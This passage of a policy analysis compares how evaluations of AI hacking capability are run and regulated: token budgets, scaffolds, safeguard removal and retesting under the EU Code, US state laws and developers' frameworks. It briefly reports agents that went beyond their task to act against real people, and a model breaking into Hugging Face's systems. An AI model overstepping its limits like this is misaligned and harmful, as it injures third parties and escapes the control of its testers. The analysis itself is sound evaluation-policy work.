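The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 50 million, the larger of the two budgets in UK AISI's July measurements, would have stopped at least half of the successful runs before they finished. The fastest run cost about $50, which corresponds to about 22 million tokens if tokens cost roughly the same in each run. Under the 2.5 million cap that UK AISI keeps for its narrow tasks, the model would almost certainly have failed every time, and an evaluator could have accurately reported that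 it never got into the network.

The same problem affects the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Thesis9 reports that, according to UK AISI, this model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Its failures may only show that the testers stopped too early, so they are weaker evidence than the other models' successes, which prove that those models can do the task under the test conditions.

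UK AISI reported more about partial progress in an earlier test, on a smaller and weakly defended network called The Last Ones. It divided the attack into 32 steps and plotted how many each model had completed as it spent more tokens, up to 100 million. Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. A pass or fail result would not have shown that Claude Opus 4.6 got halfway on average. The plot also shows whether a model was still making progress when its token budget ran out, which a regulator needs to know to judge whether the budget was large enough.

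According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network for the Zero Energy test. It then needed only four days in November, shortly before the model's release, to test GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluator starting from nothing could hardly do comparable work in the 20 business days that the EU Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

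### What the result means for ordinary use

UK AISI switched off the cyber safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra for the test. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where safeguards are on. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help, and that only approved security users can get a more permissive version.

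Because the safeguards were off, the attacker in this test is closer to someone who has stolen the weights, found a reliable way around the refusals or obtained the permissive version under false pretences than to an ordinary subscriber. Such a person could easily afford $168.

The other conditions also differed from those of a real attack:

| Condition | In the test | Likely effect on the result |
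|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Automated protection on the computers, but no security staff | Made the attack easier |
| Starting access | More than intended, because of a setup error | Made the attack easier |
| One Windows security feature | Off, because it didn't work well in the simulation | Probably made the attack easier |
| Internet access | None | Made the attack harder |
| Human help | None | Made the attack harder |
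| Size and type of network | Small, without cloud services or real users | Fewer ways in, but less to search |

The setup error was in a router. Zorz quotes UK AISI's explanation that the models could make their connections appear to come from inside the network, and so reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. UK AISI considers this equivalent to assuming that an attacker already has a foothold. The next version of the network will have two starting points, one outside and one inside, so that testers can measure each part of the attack separately.

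Zorz also reports that UK AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results, so the institute wants people to read them as "a floor, not a ceiling". They are a floor for the models' ability in this environment, but not for the danger to a real company, because several of the conditions helped the models. The test provides no evidence on whether the models could avoid detection by an alert security team, and UK AISI didn't measure how much they would help a human attacker.

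OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its own framework. UK AISI, whose test used a published configuration, considers its results consistent with that rating. The EU Code gives external evaluators much the same role in checking developers' own assessments, though it allows exceptions.

### Realistic tools can cause real harm

Zero Energy had no internet connection, although almost any real attacker would have one. An attacker could download a program or look up a newly published weakness, while the models had to rely on what they knew, what was on the starting machine and tools they built.

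UK AISI had learned about the risks of more realistic conditions a few months earlier, from a hacking test in which it gave agents internet access to imitate an attacker's tools. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that agents in a small number of runs went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October, it had tightened controls on internet access and begun to monitor tests as they ran. It had also reconsidered how it designs tests and their environments, and was able to resume most of its work.

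The International Network recommends switching off internet access where it isn't essential, but its reason is that agents may look up the answers. Evaluators have two good reasons to cut the connection, but doing so will probably lead them to underestimate what the model can do. Under the EU Code, a Signatory could document the missing connection and leave a larger safety margin. But if it planned to sell an agent with a browser, it would need a well-isolated imitation of the web or very close supervision.

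### Guidance on testing agents

The International Network's guide covers *automated evaluations*, in which a computer scores the answers, and is intended for outside evaluators who use existing sets of tasks. It excludes tests of agents, where tools and scaffolds matter most, because these tests raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and the isolated environment in which the agent works. The network says that many of the guide's practices apply to agents anyway, and they are mostly just as sensible there.

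The guide refers readers to four other documents for the remaining questions: a preliminary draft from the US agency NIST (AI 800-2), an example protocol for agent evaluations from the non-profit METR, a paper by Rabanser and colleagues on the reliability of agents, and one by Zhu and colleagues on building rigorous agent benchmarks. Evaluators therefore have no single international text to follow, and none of the four documents is binding.

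In its guide, the network addresses the conflict between comparing models fairly and finding each one's best performance. It advises evaluators to keep the scoring the same in every case but let prompts and settings vary when looking for the best performance. A developer could apply the same principle to scaffolds, for example by giving each of two models the scaffold that suits it and counting success the same way for both.

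The guide is less demanding than NIST's instruction to maximise performance. It defines elicitation as aiming for the level of ability relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure, which isn't always the model's upper limit. A company testing how well a customer service program works, for example, may not need fifty million tokens per question. In a test of whether a model could help a determined criminal, the relevant level is much closer to the maximum, so in safety testing the guide and NIST's instruction may lead to similar amounts of work.

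Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and rejected, how much reasoning they allowed, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. The guide doesn't specify whether a cheaper version of a test can still count as good practice, or which steps a poorly funded evaluator should do first. These gaps matter for the EU Code because it relies on independent evaluators. A small firm could follow every step it could afford and still test a model on a smaller budget than a serious attacker would use. The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it can help an evaluator produce an accurate score of 12% but not decide whether that score is low enough.

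### How the advice could become binding

The institutes' advice is most likely to affect what regulators require through the EU Code. Signatories have promised state-of-the-art elicitation, and the AI Office could cite the institutes' publications as evidence of what good evaluators already do. A Signatory that tuned its scaffold on the scored tasks, or never read the logs of its failed runs, would have trouble defending its test. Following all of the advice wouldn't guarantee compliance, because the Code defines the state of the art as going beyond accepted best practice. The network's guide is not part of the Code, although it cites the Code's Appendix 3 in a footnote and the EU is a member of the network.

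In California, a large developer could bind itself to follow UK AISI's protocol by promising to do so in its published framework. New York's act will have a similar effect from January 2027.

A contract can be more exact than any of these texts. A developer that hires an outside evaluator could agree to provide a version of the model without safeguards and a budget of 100 million tokens per run. The evaluator could agree to reserve separate tasks for the final score and hand over the logs. Either side could enforce those terms, even though the advice behind them is voluntary.

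## How do developers fill the gaps?

The laws and the EU Code leave most choices about tools, token budgets and retesting to developers, so much depends on the companies' own safety policies. Anthropic had a fairly exact rule about later enhancements until it dropped the rule in a February 2026 rewrite of its policy. OpenAI includes tools in its definition of the most dangerous abilities but commits to few specific occasions for retesting.

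### Which document counts

Each of the two companies has a voluntary policy and a separate document written for regulators. Anthropic published the first version of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it added a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow this framework, and California can penalise the company if it doesn't. Departing from the Responsible Scaling Policy would break a public promise but would not violate that requirement.

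OpenAI's voluntary policy is the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 the company added the Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU, but OpenAI (2026) still called the older document "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. By then one unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI had concluded that another, Astra, might have reached its critical threshold for hacking.

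Company policies of this kind came before the laws. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### Anthropic's rule of 2024

Anthropic adopted two triggers for a full assessment in October 2024 and kept them in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). A model needed the assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo one. That meant either a fourfold rise in *Effective Compute* or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, including better prompts and scaffolds.

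Effective Compute resembles the compute-equivalent gain of Davidson and colleagues. It rises fourfold if the new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have with four times the training compute. But Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when a model has no scaffold, so it would not have reflected a tool with a gain of 20, like Toolformer's.

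The six-month trigger was meant to catch such improvements. Anthropic based it on elapsed time because it had no metric for how large an improvement was. A scaffold that doubled a model's success rate in January could therefore go untested until the summer, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, asked for an earlier assessment.

The assessment itself was demanding. Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". An enhancement was widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. Researchers had to:

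- test the model without safety training, on the assumption that attackers might steal the weights or get around refusals;
- consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts available to a realistic attacker;
- at a minimum, fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often;
- leave headroom in case someone stole the model or fine-tuned it in the following months;
- forecast informally how far elicitation and further training would raise the results before the next full assessment.

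In the last two items, the allowance for later improvements comes with a rough time period, which the EU Code's safety margin lacks. Anthropic conceded that the effects of future improvements were very difficult to estimate.

The strictest rule also did not cover hacking, the risk for which tools and token budgets make the clearest measured difference. It applied to the thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. Anthropic put hacking on a separate list of abilities under investigation. It promised to test those abilities either before or after release but set no threshold for them.

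### The numbers in the first version

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the 2023 policy was even more specific. It required Anthropic to test every three months, spend 1% of compute on elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer between a model and a danger threshold.

If the 1% meant 1% of training compute, it would be enough for a lot of testing, about 15,000 runs of 50 million tokens each with the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. It was also a measure of effort that an outsider could have checked. The drafters of the EU Code looked for such a measure and gave up.

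Davidson and colleagues estimated more than fivefold gains for most of the enhancements they reviewed. The sixfold buffer might therefore have covered one typical enhancement, but probably not two combined.

Anthropic dropped all three numbers in October 2024. It explained that the three-month interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that specific methods could go out of date. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late, which gave its teams time to improve their elicitation. It also hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques couldn't produce confident predictions of that kind. This is useful evidence for anyone who wants regulators to prescribe a margin, because a leading developer tried for a year to apply its own and found that its methods weren't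 good enough.

### What replaced the rule

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 in February, it promised to strengthen what had worked and to increase transparency and accountability. The main new measure is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months under version 3.4. The report covers every model Anthropic has publicly deployed and some that it uses only internally, and it documents each model's evaluations, results and safeguards.

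This is an improvement in one respect, because every public model now appears in every report. Under the old triggers, a model that was not notably more capable needed no further testing. But the list of things that testers must do is gone, and version 3.4 has no rule about scaffolds, fine-tuning, tool use or removing safeguards. The closest substitute is a promise to "put significant effort into investigating" the case that a model is dangerous.

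Anthropic also publishes an analysis between Risk Reports when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A new tool for an existing model doesn't fit either condition well. Anthropic would still have to cover that model in its next Risk Report, but the policy doesn't require new tests for the report, so the results could predate the tool.

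Anthropic's new policy describes attackers more concretely than most official texts do. One of its thresholds concerns a team that could use a model to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic describes such a team as having millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. NIST's attacker profiles don't specify a budget. An evaluator could use Anthropic's description to estimate a reasonable amount of fine-tuning and computing, although the policy doesn't ask for that.

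Anthropic says the wording is looser because it can't specify in great detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe and leaves the form of the argument open. It acknowledges that with this approach, developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is.

Anthropic's other commitments still apply after the rewrite. As a Signatory to the EU Code, it still has to use state-of-the-art elicitation for models it sells in the EU. Version 3.4 also has no threshold for hacking, so the compliance framework is the more important document on that subject.

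### How OpenAI builds tools into its thresholds

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework divides most risks into tiers. The third and highest tier for hacking covers a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also reaches this tier if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal. For biology, a model can reach the third tier if people can connect it to tools and equipment to complete the whole process of making a dangerous agent.

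These definitions settle a question that the laws leave open, because the third tier for hacking describes what a model can do with tools. A team that tested only the bare model couldn't honestly conclude that it was below that tier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework. It used similar terms, saying that Astra could do these things "with the right tools and access".

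OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the High threshold. A model that reaches the higher Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. If tests early in development fail to elicit a model's full capabilities, a dangerous model could therefore lack those safeguards while OpenAI's own engineers are already giving it tools.

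The tiers don't specify a success rate, a token budget or a number of attempts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for hacking vague. It also objects that the threshold depends on "automating" attacks, when a model might greatly help human hackers well before it could replace them. A similar objection applies to the second tier in the newer Frontier Governance Framework, since both of its examples of removing bottlenecks involve automation.

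OpenAI says that one round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, and that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. These statements are also hard to reconcile, because a lower bound can't by itself show that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI considers other evidence too, such as expert red-teaming and resource-intensive tests by third parties, so whether a low score is reassuring depends on that evidence and on the unspecified safety margin.

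| Subject | Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning in tests | Consider what a realistic attacker could use; basic fine-tuning for tool use as a minimum | No specific rule | "State-of-the-art evaluations"; top tiers for hacking and biology refer to tools |
| Tests without safeguards | Required | No specific rule | No specific rule |
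| Later enhancements | Headroom and an informal forecast | Plans for continued monitoring; no set margin | Elicitation is a lower bound; "appropriate safety margins" |
| Regular reassessment | After six months of accumulated enhancements | Risk Report every three to six months | Decides every six months whether to update the EU Model Report |
| Other triggers | Fourfold rise in Effective Compute; the officer's discretion | A significantly more capable public model; certain internal models | An updated model, or reason to suspect a material change in risk |
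| "Substantially modified" in California | SB 53 not yet passed | Left to a separate compliance framework | Phrase not used |

### When OpenAI tests again

OpenAI wrote its reassessment rules for the EU Code, but they require updates in fewer cases than the Code does. OpenAI considers a six-monthly update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code's exception has no materiality test, and it also requires that the model's propensities and affordances have not changed. If OpenAI connected a model to a new database and considered its capabilities the same, OpenAI's rules would let it skip an update that the Code seems to require.

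OpenAI's list of reasons for an update between the regular dates omits two of the Code's examples: additional tools and more inference compute. The list includes further training, a serious incident, and new uses or integrations "into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk. The last of these covers a tool in OpenAI's own products, but none of the examples mentions a customer's agent or a scaffold built by someone else. The list isn't exhaustive, though, and these could still fall under the general test of whether something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk.

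In the EU, the Code's own text still applies to OpenAI as a Signatory, so OpenAI's narrower summary is no defence. In California, OpenAI must follow its own framework, so narrower commitments make compliance easier.

OpenAI also runs lighter tests, but it says only that it "may from time to time" conduct them at suitable trigger points, which may include the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. It would be very hard to prove that a company had broken a promise worded like this.

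METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows that more specific wording is possible. It is a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. METR doesn't present it as state of the art or as its own recommendation. During development, the imaginary company runs lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each stage of post-training, before more teams get access and before it grants the model new tools. Once the model is on the market, the company runs a full assessment after any material change in the model's affordances.

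| Question | EU Code | OpenAI | METR's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must stay the same to skip the six-monthly update? | Capabilities, propensities and affordances | Capabilities, apart from immaterial changes | Capabilities, propensities and affordances |
| When do lighter tests take place? | At points the Signatory chooses and justifies | "From time to time", with two possible triggers | At each of several listed events |
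| Do new tools count by name? | Yes, as a reason to update the Model Report | No, though integrations into OpenAI's systems do | Yes, as a trigger for lighter tests in development |

An earlier draft of METR's example, from August 2025, also had a numerical tier for hacking. A model reached it if, after elicitation, it could solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. That is much easier to check than OpenAI's third tier, but it doesn't specify a token budget. The best models in UK AISI's July measurements were comfortably above this tier with 50 million tokens, but it isn't clear whether they would reach it with 2.5 million.

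### What counts as "substantially modified"

SB 53 leaves each large developer to explain in its framework what counts as a substantial modification. OpenAI's framework doesn't contain the words "substantially modified".

OpenAI could argue that it covers the subject in other words. It treats the EU Model Report and the Californian transparency report as the same document, and it explains when it will update the Model Report, but only for models "subject to the EU AI Act". The passage on lighter tests has no such limit and mentions both updated models and material changes in risk. However, that passage explains when OpenAI may test a model, and the only report it mentions is the Model Report. California's attorney general could reasonably argue that the description is missing, though OpenAI could reasonably reply that readers can infer one.

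Anthropic leaves statutory definitions to its compliance framework. In a separate proposal for a federal law, Anthropic recommended that developers publish system cards at deployment and update them when they substantially modify a model. Naming new tools as a modification would be a small extension of this recommendation, but Anthropic also asked for flexible standards that don't lock in particular technical methods.

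### What system cards are for

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model release. Its Risk Reports follow a separate schedule and are meant to be more thorough. OpenAI also ties its system cards to launches, and publishes details of its assessments in them "or in other reporting when a model launches". Neither company commits in its policy to publishing a revised card when an existing model gets a browser, a command line or a larger token limit. Abraham and Bucknall found that release notes seldom fill this gap.

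The policies don't set a minimum for what a card must disclose about test conditions. Anthropic commits to reporting evaluations and results, and OpenAI commits to reporting the results of its risk assessment. A card could meet both commitments without naming the scaffold, listing the tools, or giving the token budget and the number of attempts. The public knows how many tokens GPT-6.2 Astra needed to break into the Zero Energy network because UK AISI chose to publish the figure.

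In its review of its first year, Anthropic said that some of its tests had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting", which readers could not have known from the scores alone. Best-of-N means generating several answers and choosing the best one, and chain-of-thought prompting means asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic had recorded these gaps in an internal report. It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and began to track such gaps systematically.

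That judgement may well have been right for the models of 2024. But repeated attempts raised newer models' scores on every benchmark that McFadyen and colleagues used, so leaving out such a technique can matter near a threshold. Outside readers can adjust a score for missing techniques only if the developer says which ones it used.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, and risk management specialists have since scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

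The marks are low partly because they hold developers to the standards of aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules. The percentages also cover all of risk management, so they don't show how good a company's elicitation is. A developer with excellent tests and weak governance could get the same total as one with the opposite problem. The marks also don't measure compliance with the EU Code or SB 53. They can go out of date quickly because developers revise their policies often, and Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

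### Why the companies publish so little detail

Anthropic gives four main reasons for removing material from a public Risk Report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It discloses that each redaction exists and tries to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees see the full report. An outside reviewer must also see it if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the redactions are too extensive for an outside reader to judge Anthropic's conclusions. The reviewer then comments publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

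These safeguards are better than a promise to be open, but they protect only information that was originally in the report. If Anthropic's staff never recorded how many attempts a model had, the company has nothing to redact and no redaction to disclose.

Security is a much stronger reason to withhold the design of a hacking scaffold than to withhold token budgets, costs and the number of runs. UK AISI has published all three for OpenAI's most capable hacking models. Trade secrecy is also a more plausible reason to withhold the scaffold's design, which may be part of a product, than to withhold a list of its tools.

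Anthropic also argues that test methods go out of date. That is a reason not to set next year's token budget in advance, but it doesn't affect whether a developer should publish the budget it used last month.

If a company fully disclosed its test conditions, readers could judge whether a score was realistic, but they would still have to guess how low a score, or how strong a set of safeguards, the company considers good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this criticism of OpenAI's safeguards against misuse, finding it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

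## How exact are the requirements when applied to one case?

Regulators' expectations differ widely when a developer adds tools to one model over six months. The EU Code calls for several rounds of tests and, on a strict reading, most of them come before the release. California and New York mainly require a report at release. The federal advice covers many of the same topics as the Code but is not binding.

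### A fictional case

In this hypothetical case, a large developer has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, has annual revenue above $500 million and has signed the Code. In mid-March 2027 it releases the model in the EU, California and New York. Customers can buy a finished agent with a command line, or connect their own software to the model. The case leaves out Illinois, which also has a frontier-model law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

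Before the release, the developer runs 40 simulated cyberattacks. The model has a command line and a budget of 5 million tokens per attack, the same as a customer's limit for one run. It succeeds in 8 attacks, or 20%. The developer considers any rate above 50% unacceptable, so its safety margin is 30 percentage points. In its public framework, the developer promises appropriate tests, and a new report after any significant change in capability. The framework doesn't mention tools.

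In May, the developer adds a browser. In July, an outside programmer publishes a free skill that raises the model's success rate on the same 40 attacks to 45%. In September, the developer raises the limit to 50 million tokens per run.

| Event | EU Code | California and New York | NIST's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: release with a command line | Full assessment and Model Report; the test should probably include the browser and a larger budget | Public report; tests only as the framework promises | Maximise performance; allow for stronger attackers |
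| May: browser | New assessment before launch if the change is material and the March test didn't cover it | New report if the developer counts this as a substantial modification | Test the model in the new product |
| July: outsider's skill | Probably a new assessment and an updated Model Report | Nothing, unless the company repeats an outdated claim | Update the risk estimate |
| September: tenfold token limit | New assessment before the change; six-monthly update also due | Probably nothing, unless the framework's own trigger applies | Allow for what attackers can now afford |

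### March: the release

Under the Code, the March test should include the command line because it is part of the product. It should very probably include the browser too, because signatories must match integrations "planned or considered for the model", and a company that launches a browser in May will almost certainly have discussed it by March.

Lawyers for the company and the AI Office could disagree about the token budget. The company's lawyer would argue that customers can't use more than 5 million tokens in a run, so a test at that limit matches the expected use. The AI Office's lawyer would reply that the test must also match attackers, who can save their notes from one run and start another. Samwald and colleagues name rate limits among the settings that testers can adapt, which suggests that a limit on customers needn't apply to testers. UK AISI's cost figures also show that an attacker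 could easily afford more tokens. The AI Office's lawyer has the better argument, but would have no figure to cite.

California and New York require a public summary of the assessment and its results. The company can report a 20% success rate without disclosing the token limit, and neither law requires it to test with a browser. But the company promises only "appropriate" tests in its framework, which is probably not detailed enough for New York.

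The company must also have filed a disclosure statement in New York. The act is much more exact about this statement than about any safety test. The version published by the New York State Senate sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

NIST advises evaluators to maximise the model's performance and to account for attackers who have more resources than the evaluators do. A company that runs a single test at 5 million tokens does neither, but it breaks no federal law by ignoring the advice.

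### May: the browser

If the March test included the browser, the company can reuse the result. Otherwise, it must decide before the launch whether the browser materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. If it does, the company needs a full assessment and an updated Model Report before launching. If the company allows the Code's usual 20 business days for testing, it would have to start the test in early April, about three weeks after the release, to launch on 3 May.

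The lawyers could disagree about the grammar of Measure 7.6, which lists as one ground for an update that a model's affordances have changed "materially, such as through further post-training, access to additional tools". The AI Office's lawyer could read this to mean that any new tool is a material change, including any browser. The company's lawyer would read it to mean that new tools can cause a material change but don't always. The company's lawyer might add that this browser is a small change, because a model whose command line is connected to the internet can already download web pages.

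The company's reading is more natural, since otherwise even a calculator would require a full assessment. But the company still has to judge how much the browser adds, and it can hardly do that responsibly without at least a light test.

In the two states, the company needs a new transparency report only if the model is "substantially modified". Under the company's framework, this depends on whether the model's capabilities have changed significantly. If the company never measures how the browser affects those capabilities, it can truthfully say that it knows of no such change.

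A state lawyer could challenge that position. The text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA requires the framework to describe how the developer "determines" when its models are substantially modified. A company with a criterion but no way to check it arguably hasn't described how it determines this. The company would answer that the law requires a description of its approach and doesn't prescribe a test, and no provision settles which reading is right.

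NIST recommends testing a model again "when integrated into a downstream system or interface", which fits the browser well. But it lists this among the evaluations before deployment and doesn't specify whether they must be repeated for each later addition to a product.

### July: the outsider's skill

The company should first check whether the new score is right. An increase from 8 successful attacks to 18 would rarely happen by chance. But if the programmer tuned the skill on the same 40 attacks, it may do worse on others, so the company should test it on new ones.

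If the result holds, the model is still under the 50% limit, but its margin has shrunk from thirty points to five. That very probably materially undermines its justification, in which case the Code would require a new assessment even though the company changed nothing.

The lawyers could also disagree about whether the March test was good enough. The AI Office's lawyer would say that the skill consists of prompts and scripts, which are ordinary means of elicitation, and that a competent team should have found something similar. The company's lawyer would call this hindsight, because a test only has to be state of the art on the day it takes place. The answer depends on what was known in March. If programmers were already using similar skills with rival models and the company knew it, the company should have tested with one. If the skill relies on a method that someone invented in June, the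 company has a good defence.

They would also disagree about the deadline. The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for the update. The company might want to combine it with the six-monthly update, due in mid-September. The AI Office could answer that 20 business days is enough for most tests, which suggests a deadline in late August.

The company's plans strengthen the case for the earlier date. In July, it already intends to multiply the token limit by ten. Combined with the skill, the higher limit could easily take the model past 50%. Measure 4.2 requires action when a Signatory can reasonably foresee that the risks will "soon" become unacceptable, so the company may have to restrict the model or postpone the higher limit before any test shows a score above 50%.

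Neither state requires a new report, because the developer has deployed nothing new. But both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer tells a customer in August that its model succeeds in only 20% of attacks, it will struggle to show good faith. It is less clear whether the developer can leave its March report online unchanged. A state lawyer might call the report a continuing statement, while the developer would say that it made the statement in March, when the report was accurate. Both laws ban "making" such statements, which favours the developer.

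Under NIST's advice, the company would update its risk estimate. It would also compare the model with the tools attackers already have, which could lower the estimate. If three rival models also reach 45% with the skill, withdrawing this one would do little to protect anyone.

### September: ten times the tokens

The Code is clearest about the higher token limit. Measure 7.6 lists an increase in inference compute as a possible ground for an update, and the company is making the change deliberately, so any assessment it triggers must be finished before customers get the higher limit. The six-monthly update is due anyway. The company can't skip it by claiming that nothing has changed since March, because it has added a browser and is raising the token limit.

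The new test should combine the command line, the browser, the skill and 50 million tokens. Testing each separately could miss how they work together. For instance, the skill might make the model try many routes into a network, most of which it would have to abandon if limited to 5 million tokens.

The company's lawyer's last argument is that a token limit is a commercial setting, so raising it changes the price list and not the model. This argument is weak because Appendix 1.3 lists access to computing power among affordances. It could also hurt the company's case, because if attackers could get around the limit by restarting a run, the March test was too small.

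Under the state laws, raising the token limit is even less likely than adding a browser to count as a substantial modification, because it changes neither the weights nor the software around them.

The European test could still lead to an American report. If it showed a success rate of 60%, the company would know of a significant change in capability, and it promises in its own framework to make a new report after such a change. If it had sold the model only in the United States and never run the test, it might have had nothing to report. More immediately, 60% is above the company's limit, so under the Code it couldn't release the change in the EU without adding safeguards and reassessing the risks.

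### How exact each text is

The table grades four texts on the matters raised by the case. "Fixed number" means the text gives a figure the developer must observe. "Stated minimum" means it sets a duty with a lower limit expressed in words. "Example only" means it gives an example without requiring it. "Developer's choice" means it mentions the subject but lets the developer decide what to do. "Silent" means it doesn't mention the subject.

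| Subject | EU Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | NIST AI 800-1 (advice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools to include | Stated minimum | Silent | Silent | Example only |
| Scaffold quality | Stated minimum | Silent | Silent | Example only |
| Effort | Example only | Silent | Silent | Developer's choice |
| Actor to match | Stated minimum | Silent | Silent | Example only |
| Time horizon (how far ahead to look) | Developer's choice | Silent | Silent | Developer's choice |
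| Retest trigger | Fixed number | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Example only |
| Record of the configuration | Stated minimum | Silent | Silent | Example only |

The one fixed number is the Code's six-month interval, which applies only to a Signatory's most capable models and has exceptions. It covers when to test rather than how. Between the regular dates, a Signatory has to judge whether the word "materially" applies. The state laws' triggers lead to a new report but don't by themselves require a new test. NIST's example, a new major version of the model, also concerns reports.

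The Code's best-known figure for effort, 20 business days, is an example. It measures time, not tokens or attempts, so a team could spend 20 days on a test and still cap its budget at 5 million tokens. NIST's instruction to maximise performance in effect lets evaluators choose when to stop, although it sounds stricter.

The Code's stated minimums for tools and scaffolds leave the Signatory some choice, but they still limit how it can test. The developer in this case couldn't defend a test that gave the model no command line, whatever it wrote in its scenarios.

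The Code is probably stronger on records than on any other subject in the table. Besides the Model Report, Measure 10.1 requires detailed descriptions of the tests, "including their results and strategies", and, as far as the Signatory knows, of how the model fits into AI systems. The Signatory must keep both descriptions for at least ten years after release. The AI Office could therefore ask in 2030 why the company chose 5 million tokens in March 2027.

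New York's grades match California's because the table shows which subjects a law covers. The duty to describe matters "in detail" adds no subjects, but it should make New York's frameworks easier to check.

### The terms that decide the disputes

The Code defines *state of the art* as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what providers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. Read literally, the definition means that a technique stops being enough once every provider has accepted it, so the standard rises without anyone amending the text.

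The definition doesn't specify how a Signatory can identify the forefront when a rival keeps its best scaffold secret. Published work is the fairest measure, and by that measure a budget of 5 million tokens looks low for 2027, because UK AISI published results in 2026 from runs that used more than 70 million.

Recital (a) accepts a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. This exception might cover an old model that can't write a working program, but it couldn't cover a model that succeeds in a fifth of simulated attacks. Recital (f) also favours recognising alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A company could therefore defend a small token budget by showing that results obtained with it reliably predict those of much larger runs.

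The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A Signatory may therefore be able to use ordinary best practice where the Code requires only something appropriate, as it does for trigger points, scenarios and monitoring after release. Ordinary best practice isn't enough for elicitation, where the Code requires "at least" the state of the art.

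The definition has no legal effect in California. If the company promises "appropriate" tests in its California framework, a court would have to work out what the company meant by the word.

Whether the July skill was *reasonably foreseeable* to the company in March depends on how specifically one describes it. Nobody could have predicted that exact skill, but anyone who follows the field could have predicted that somebody would publish something within six months to make the model better at hacking. The broader description suits the Code's purpose better, because a safety margin is supposed to cover improvements whose details nobody knows yet.

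The company's own documents could also count against it. Measure 1.1 requires a Signatory to estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. If the company wrote in March that it expected such a model by autumn, it could hardly call the July result a surprise. The state laws also limit catastrophic risk to "foreseeable" risk, so whether the company could have foreseen the result matters under them too.

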